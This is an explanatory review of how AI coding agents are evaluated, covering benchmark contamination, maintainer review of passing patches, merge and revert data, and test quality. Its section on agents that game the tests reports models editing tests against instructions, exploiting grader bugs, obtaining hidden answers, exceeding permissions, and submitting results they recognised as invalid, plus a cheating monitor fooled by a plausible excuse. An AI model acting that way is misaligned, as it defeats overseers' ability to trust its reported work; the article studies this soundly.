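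"Right" here means only that a patch solves the reported problem, which is a lower standard than a maintainer's. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. The arithmetic also treats the grader's error rates as fixed, but they would change if an agent remembered the answers or looked for weaknesses in the tests.

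### Fixes that models had memorised

SWE-bench's tasks, and the human fixes that solve them, are on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data. When a benchmark's answers end up in that data, researchers call the benchmark contaminated. OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, and implemented it.

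OpenAI then tested for memorised answers more systematically, using GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the reference fix in front of it, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks:

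- GPT-5.2, given a short phrase from a description, produced the exact condition that the human programmer had added, and named the right class and method.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change along with its file and method, and quoted the comment above it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, returned details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

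This proves that the models had seen at least some of the answers. It doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory, because OpenAI published examples, not a count. A model that can recite a fix after persistent questioning might not recall it during an ordinary attempt, although GPT-5.2 did in the `edit_only` case. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. Contamination and bad tests therefore make each other worse, because an agent that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes where an equally capable agent without that memory fails.

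Remembering Django's release notes helps a model fix Django, as it would help an experienced programmer, but it is of little use in a company's private codebase, which no model should have read. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made from code that the company licensed from other businesses. The best model there, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of its attempts, far below the 80% that models reached on the public benchmarks. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of memory, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and work such as correcting a company's billing or tax calculations is probably harder than a 15-minute Django fix.

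AI companies knew about memorisation while still advertising the scores. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a note to the SWE-Bench Pro result saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its own memorisation checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench versions.

### Agents that game the tests

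An agent can also pass by test gaming, which means satisfying a check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. Researchers often call this reward hacking. Unlike accidental false accepts, it can raise the false-accept rate as models improve, because a more capable agent may be better at finding weaknesses in the grader.

METR (2026) ran into this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. But the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade, and in some runs it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more of this than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR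 did with those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes measures how well the model gets past the grader. Counting them as failures makes the most sense for someone who needs the work done, though it may underestimate what the model could have achieved without the shortcut. This approach also depends on catching the cheating, since every undetected case still counts as a success.

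METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions.

In METR's evaluation, it was difficult to decide which successes were real. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the specification. In the leap-year example, the instructions would state the full Gregorian rule, but one test would expect 1900 to be a leap year. A correct function would fail that test, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification.

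The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 smaller problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that neither the original human fix nor an empty patch could pass. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong.

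GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the smaller problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests despite the instructions, while others left the tests alone and wrote code designed only to pass them.

Several simple measures reduced the gaming, though none worked everywhere. On the smaller problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions only lowered it from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand the task back to a person cut the rate on those tasks from 54% to 9%, but the same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

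Hiding the tests almost eliminated gaming, but it also lowered the agents' honest scores on the original tasks. Similarly, in Cognition's early experiment, Devin resolved more issues when it could see the tests. An agent needs some way to check its work, but it can use the same information to find shortcuts that pass. Letting agents read the tests but not change them was a reasonable compromise. It restored honest performance and blocked the most obvious kind of gaming, but agents could still write code aimed at particular tests.

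Agents in this experiment could pass only by cheating, whereas most real tasks can be passed honestly, so the 76% is not the share of GPT-5's ordinary passes that were fake. A pass doesn't prove bad intent either, because the agent may have decided that the tests were more up to date than the description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 defended behaviour that contradicted the task as "backward compatibility", and a second model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Microsoft gives the same reason for keeping Excel's 1900 error. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the smaller problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

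Measurements from 2026 of how often agents game their tasks vary widely, mostly because researchers gave the agents different opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so good behaviour on short tests may not carry over to long jobs.

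*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks and found a much higher rate. Across seven leading agents, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking, and instructions that stressed validity lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so an agent that can detect errors in its own work may still submit that work as finished.

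*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method of planted traps to 89 command-line coding tasks. The traps let software detect gaming without anyone having to judge it afterwards, much as a good test oracle detects bugs.

There are signs that companies can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built in September 2026, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a closely related behaviour, but the test is OpenAI's own, and a model can game a grader without exceeding its permissions.

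### The benchmarks of late 2026

Designers of newer benchmarks have responded to all three problems. To prevent memorisation, some write new tasks instead of collecting old ones. Datacurve's DeepSWE, as Epoch AI describes it, has 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects, and the solutions never appear in the projects. Its hand-written graders check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it, and agents have no internet access.

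Designers also test the graders before they test any agents. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by practising engineers. For each task, the grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that does nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. These checks directly test for false accepts and false rejects, and they would have exposed the `get_annotation` problem as soon as somebody wrote a valid solution with a different function name.

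Cognition's FrontierCode, which tests whether maintainers would accept a change, uses a similar procedure. Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then try to write a good one that the grader would wrongly fail. A language model also adapts the tests to harmless differences in an agent's code, such as function names. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they describe it once as a lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and once as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, so the number warrants caution.

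Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks and 43% more requirements that a patch must meet to score anything. Many of these requirements are deliberately unstated. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the agent should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with Terminal-Bench 4.0, another leading benchmark, where the instructions for one task describe the required behaviour in detail and explain how the hidden tests will grade it.

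But OpenAI criticised the SWE-bench family for hidden tests that enforce unstated requirements. Such a test is fair if a competent programmer could infer the requirement from the code and the request, which is a matter of judgment. One task in the first FrontierCode asked for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably insist that every line go through the function, but the failure would be a false reject if the specification covered only the program's present behaviour.

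The changes have made the benchmarks harder and widened the gaps between models' scores. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, which suggests that the company did not design the new version to favor it.

No single number summarises how good the leading models are. The table below combines scores from Pigott, from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

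| Benchmark | Leading model in the comparison | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (November) | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% | 42.8% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (November) | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | 65.5% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE (November) | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index (September) | Claude Fable 5.1, 70 | 67 |

The same OpenAI model scores from 43 to 67, depending on the tasks and the grading. ExpertCrowd-SWE also gives partial credit, so Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% is not the share of tasks it completed. The order of the models can change too. Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in the Coding Agent Index but 17 points behind it in ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks use different tasks and different software around the models. Artificial Analysis ran each model in its own company's coding tool, while Pigott ran all of them on one platform.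 Brand and Denain found that such software differences could matter a good deal in 2025, when a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%.

Keeping tasks private protects them from memorisation, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad tests, as they could with SWE-bench. Pigott compromised by releasing 24 tasks with their graders and results and holding back the other 76. Cognition doesn't currently plan to publish its tasks, but it lets other companies submit models. Benchmarks that AI companies keep entirely to themselves are harder to defend. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, but according to Ganhotra, the company disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was checked. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how many of those passes were wrong.

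## Do fixes that pass the tests survive review and use?

A patch that passes a benchmark's tests still has to satisfy a maintainer before it is merged, and then it has to work for the project's users. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers reviewed patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and rejected most of those that had passed the tests.

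### METR's maintainer study

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

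The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they ordinarily would, and METR did not tell them where a patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR mixed the agents' patches with 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes.

This is a low rate for code that was already in the maintainers' own projects. But they rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. Maintainers will also reject some of an agent's patches on close calls, and METR did not want to blame the agent for those rejections.

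It therefore divided each score by the score that the human fixes got from the same judge. All the human fixes pass the tests, so the automated scores stay the same. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR reports an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together the two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

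| | Tests | Maintainers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with an accepted patch | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Same, as a share of the human result | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

(The numbers in the second row don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) The maintainers accepted about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches over close calls as often as good human ones. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty, but even a gap of about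 15 points is substantial.

The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions also appears in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Seeing the same issue several times did not make the maintainers noticeably harsher or more lenient. METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes judged by the maintainers' decisions. Most tasks in the benchmark are short and similar in length, so these two numbers are much less certain than the fact that they differ.

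### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. From most to least serious, METR's categories are:

1. **Core functionality.** The patch does not solve the reported problem, or it has bugs.
2. **Breaks other code.** The patch damages something else in the project.
3. **Other.** The maintainer did not record a specific reason.
4. **Code quality.** The code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

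Only the first two are clearly false accepts by the tests. A patch with poor code quality may do exactly what the user asked, but maintainers have good reason to reject it because they will have to read and change the code for years.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do the job. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, but on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, its only problem was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

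### What the study leaves uncertain

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. An agent could probably fix many of the quality problems if someone pointed them out, or avoid them if its instructions described the project's standards better.

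The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The patches applied to old versions of the projects, so the maintainers reviewed them without continuous integration, the system that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. METR told them the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which favoured the agents. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

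METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified a month earlier gives some reason to doubt this, because it found many tests that reject correct work. But when METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue. Those patches were not a random sample, but correcting for an error rate of that size made little difference to the results.

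The study's weakest finding is that the gap is growing. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. If that continued, benchmarks would increasingly exaggerate progress. But the estimate comes from five models and has a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could explain it. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five that METR did not count as state of the art at its release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

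An earlier, much smaller study had similar results. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. On average, the tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they were.

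Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original fixes, but they suggest that the rejected patches had considerable value.

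### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blinded review with the models of 2026. The closest substitutes turn reviewers' standards into automated checks. For Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had maintainers specify criteria such as which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. A language model judges style. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, though scores have risen since.

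Snorkel AI (2026), a company that sells data for training and testing models, has a similar benchmark called Senior SWE-Bench. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7%. Each model solved 33 tasks to this standard, but all three solved only 13 of the same tasks, and at least one model solved 55. A user who ran all three and could tell which patch was good would therefore do much better than any one model, though that judgment is hard to automate.

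Neither benchmark directly measures the gap between passing tests and passing review. *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes closer by using one set of tests for the requested behaviour and another for requirements that reviewers raised, such as compatibility with existing code. Many repairs passed the first set and failed the second. So the problem METR found probably persists, but METR's 24-point figure comes from 2024 and 2025 models and shouldn't be applied to the agents of late 2026.

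### What gets merged in public projects

Maintainers also make real decisions about agents' work every day, and GitHub records them publicly. *AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened in 116,211 repositories. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, which are roughly GitHub's version of bookmarks. OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened these pull requests, the latest of them in July 2025.

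In this part of the data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 43% of Copilot's, and 76% of a sample of pull requests written by people. These rates do not establish that Codex wrote better code than people, or that Copilot's code was wrong more than half the time.

An agent's merge rate depends partly on which tasks people give it. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), changes to documentation and build settings get merged more easily than more complex or subjective work, and rejected changes tend to be larger. An agent that mostly corrects documentation can therefore have a high merge rate without being good at fixing bugs.

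The person who merges a change is often the person who ran the agent. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work through their user's account, and in 81% to 95% of the merged cases, that same user merged the change. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so somebody else has to accept their work.

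Users often merge their own agent's work quickly. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex change after four minutes. The change was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. But the code never recorded which audio the data belonged to, so it still recomputed the frequencies every time for decoded audio.

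A rejection is also weak evidence of a change's quality. In May 2025, Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents, because they duplicated text in the model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes later.

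*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites two earlier studies. One found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. The other found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

### Reverts and later fixes

What happens after a merge might be a better guide, because users have had a chance to run the code. The most obvious sign of trouble is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, the 33,596 from agents and 4,027 from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged changes, about half the human rate of 11.5%. Devin's rate was higher, at 14.5%, and the other three agents did not differ clearly from people.

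Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked instead for later pull requests that repaired a fault in a merged change. They started with fixes that touched the same files within 30 days, then used human reviewers and a language model to check whether each one corrected the earlier change. In the period covering both groups, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

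The two studies also rank the agents differently:

| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Fixed within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

The first two columns come from Kraishan and the last from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who used only projects with at least 500 stars. Their figures for individual agents cover a slightly longer period than the figure for humans, and Claude Code's is based on only 63 changes. Both studies draw on AIDev and cover roughly the same months, yet Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest rate of later fixes.

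I would put more weight on the comparison within projects. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects where agents also worked, and agents opened 9,750 pull requests in those projects. But the revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 changes, so at least 45% of them must come from other projects. If those other projects rarely revert anything, Codex will have a low revert rate for reasons unrelated to its code.

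Kraishan's method for detecting reverts adds more uncertainty. He searched for commits that touched the most heavily changed file and had a message suggesting a revert. As he notes, this misses cases where somebody rewrites the code without calling it a revert. It could also count a commit that undoes a different change to the same file.

Even perfect records of reverts would only count the faults that people noticed. Suppose people notice and revert half of all faulty human changes but only a quarter of faulty Codex changes, perhaps because nobody knows that code well. Revert rates of 11.5% for human changes and 6.1% for Codex changes would then mean that 23% of human changes and 24% of Codex changes were faulty. Codex changes would be faulty slightly more often, even though they were reverted about half as often. These detection rates are invented, but the data can't rule them out.

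Some bugs take much longer than 90 days to appear. If a project had merged the first version of `is_leap` in 2025 and its users only entered current dates, the function would give correct answers until 2100.

A later fix is also ambiguous, because it may show either that the original change was bad or that somebody was paying attention. When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent opened the fix 69.6% of the time, and half of all fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. Some users may merge early and let the agent clean up later, which is bad practice for banking software but tolerable for a small website.

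Other studies show how much the results depend on the choice of measure. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite one in which people modified agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares published studies and finds that they counted commits, lines or pull requests, over periods from three days to more than five months, and did not always compare code within the same project. According to its title, these choices "decide the verdict", which seems right for the two studies in the table.

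### Examining the merged code itself

Researchers can inspect merged code directly instead of relying on people to notice faults. In *Beyond Bug Fixes* (January 2026), Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy studied 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had made in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, on the code before and after each fix.

About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. Nearly 90% of the problems were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. SonarQube also reported 48 bugs, 41 of them at its highest severity. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crashes a Python program when that line runs.

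The differences between agents mostly disappeared once Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes. They had no human changes for comparison, so the 16% can't show whether agents are worse than people. Kraishan did compare the two, though only on security, and found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Neither method would catch the faulty `is_leap`, because `year % 4 == 0` looks suspicious only to someone who knows what it is for.

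Qi and colleagues went further and ran the code. They built the versions from before and after each of 30 merged fixes meant to improve performance, then timed the same operation 12 times per version at each of three workload sizes. A fix counted as successful if the new version was clearly faster, by at least 5%, and reached any speed-up the agent had claimed.

Of the 30 fixes, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, 3 helped but fell short of the claim, and 9 showed no significant gain or made performance worse. The results depended heavily on the workload. A fix to java-util, a collection of Java tools, replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The new search was 9% slower on the four keys in the agent's own test but 4.8 times faster on 600 keys.

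Qi and colleagues then generated new tests for the changed lines and checked whether the faster code gave the same outputs as the old version. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In 10 of these, the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways that their descriptions did not mention, on inputs that the agent's tests did not cover.

For 10 of those 14, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle:

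- A rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.
- A permission check let a failed condition on a lower-level role override permission that the role should have inherited.
- A data store crashed when a program registered its 32nd type of component.
- The binary search in java-util could miss a key if a program had added the keys in descending order.

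Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could build and run in isolation rather than a random sample. All of the fixes included a change to a test, and the pull requests date from October 2025 or earlier. Performance fixes may also be unusually risky because they replace code that already works. So 14 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often merged agent code is faulty. But maintainers or users had accepted every one of these changes, and most of the faults would only affect people with unusual data or many users. The java-util project later found and fixed the fault in its search.

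## Can agents write tests that expose their own mistakes?

All the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues ran came with changes to tests, but some still broke behaviour that the functions were meant to support. To catch its own mistake, an agent has to try an input on which the code fails and know what the right output would have been. Agents have trouble with both, especially when they can already see the faulty code.

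### When code and tests share an error

An agent that misreads the leap-year rule can put the same error into its function and its test for 1900. Adding tests for 1800 and 2100 won't help, because the agent will expect "true" for those years too. Sion and April call this a correlated failure, in which two things built on the same misreading go wrong on the same inputs. The code passes the tests, which is easy to mistake for evidence that both are right.

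Tests written after faulty code also tend to inherit its faults, as Konstantinou found in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). Even an agent that understood the task may use what the code does as the expected result.

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly existing code influences the checks an agent writes. They gave each agent one plain-language requirement, a real Python project and an implementation. The agent had to write checks that accept any program that meets the requirement and reject any that violates it. The researchers ran 100 of their tasks twice, once with a correct implementation and once with a faulty one. They told the agents to treat the requirement, not the code, as the standard, and the agents did not know which implementation they had.

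| Model | Caught the fault, shown correct code | Caught the fault, shown faulty code | Fully right, shown correct code | Fully right, shown faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 67% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 44% | 68% | 39% |

("Fully right" means that the checks caught the fault and also accepted every correct implementation.)

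Every agent did worse when it was shown faulty code. When their own checks rejected that code, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong, and often ended up with checks that accepted the code. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro blamed the code instead. They kept catching the fault, but they also rejected correct code far more often than when they hadn't seen the faulty code. Both habits are risky, because an agent has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong whenever one of its tests fails.

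### Coverage and fault detection

People often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The correct leap-year function has its whole rule on one line:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A single call to `is_leap(2024)` therefore covers the entire rule, even if the test never checks the result. Coverage measures whether a line ran, not whether any test would fail if the line were wrong.

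Mutation testing directly measures how well tests expose mistakes. A tool plants a small fault in the program, runs the tests, and records whether any test fails, then repeats this with other faults. Each altered program is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

Suppose the tests expect "false" for 2023 and "true" for 2024 and 2000. Here are three mutants, each missing one part of the rule:

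| Version | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | Do the three tests catch it? | 1900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct function | false | true | true | – | false |
| No 400-year rule: `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | false | true | **false** | Yes, with 2000 | false |
| No divisibility by 4: `year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0` | **true** | true | true | Yes, with 2023 | false |
| No century rule: `year % 4 == 0` | false | true | true | No | **true** |

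The tests have full coverage but a mutation score of 2 out of 3. The surviving mutant is the faulty function an agent might have written. Adding a test that expects "false" for 1900 catches it and raises the score to 3 out of 3.

A perfect score still depends on which mutants somebody planted. If the 400 in the function becomes 200, all four tests pass, although the function now treats 1800 and 2200 as leap years.

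Mutation testing also can't reveal a rule that the code never had. Suppose the agent starts with `year % 4 == 0` and the same three tests. Removing the only condition, divisibility by 4, makes the function always return "true", and the test for 2023 catches that. The mutation score is 1 out of 1, but the function is still wrong for 1900.

The same approach works on larger programs. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) describes an experiment on 51,382 decision outcomes in programs, such as the "yes" side of an if-statement. A tool forces each decision to go the other way, and the outcome counts as checked only if this makes a test fail.

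Coverage is a less useful measure of a test suite when the code is wrong. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a moderate correlation between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code. When models wrote tests from buggy code, the correlation was weak, and some tests asserted the buggy behaviour. Low coverage is still a clear warning, because tests cannot catch a fault in a line they never run.

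### The tests in agents' pull requests

Many changes by coding agents get little testing. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by agents. Only 49.6% of those that changed program code also changed a test.

The researchers then ran the tests for merged pull requests in the projects they could build. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. When agents had changed tests as well as code, those test changes raised average coverage of the new code from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python.

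These averages come from a minority of the pull requests. Agents' tests increased coverage of the changed code in 36% of the Java cases and 22% of the Python ones. In some of the others, existing tests already ran every changed line, but that was rare in Python. Three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain added tests that did not run the code the agent had changed.

The tests covered error handling especially poorly, missing 81% of the lines in Python error-handling blocks and 86% in Java ones, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. This code runs when something has already gone wrong, so a fault there can go unnoticed for a long time.

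Many tests that run the code check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files from AIDev by the assertions they added. An assertion is a statement that makes the test fail if a condition is false. In 80.2% of the changes, agents added no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists.

That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. The researchers examined only added lines, so they could count a change as having no assertion even if the file already contained good ones. Among newly created test files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

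The classification is also based on an assertion's form. By its definitions, `assert is_leap(2024)` is weak because it doesn't compare two values, although no test of that year could be stricter. `assert is_leap(1900) == True` counts as strong, but it checks for the wrong result because 1900 was not a leap year.

Mocks can also keep tests from exposing mistakes. A mock is a stand-in for a part of a program that is slow or awkward to use in a test, such as a bank's payment service. A test that uses one shows only that the code works with the stand-in. If the agent misunderstands how the bank's service responds, it can build the same misunderstanding into the mock. In the worst case, the mock replaces the code being tested. A test of `is_leap` that replaces the function with a mock returning "false" for 1900 will pass whatever the real function does.

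*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1.2 million commits (saved changes) from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers identified mocks by names such as "mock" and "stub", so they could not tell how many were inappropriate.

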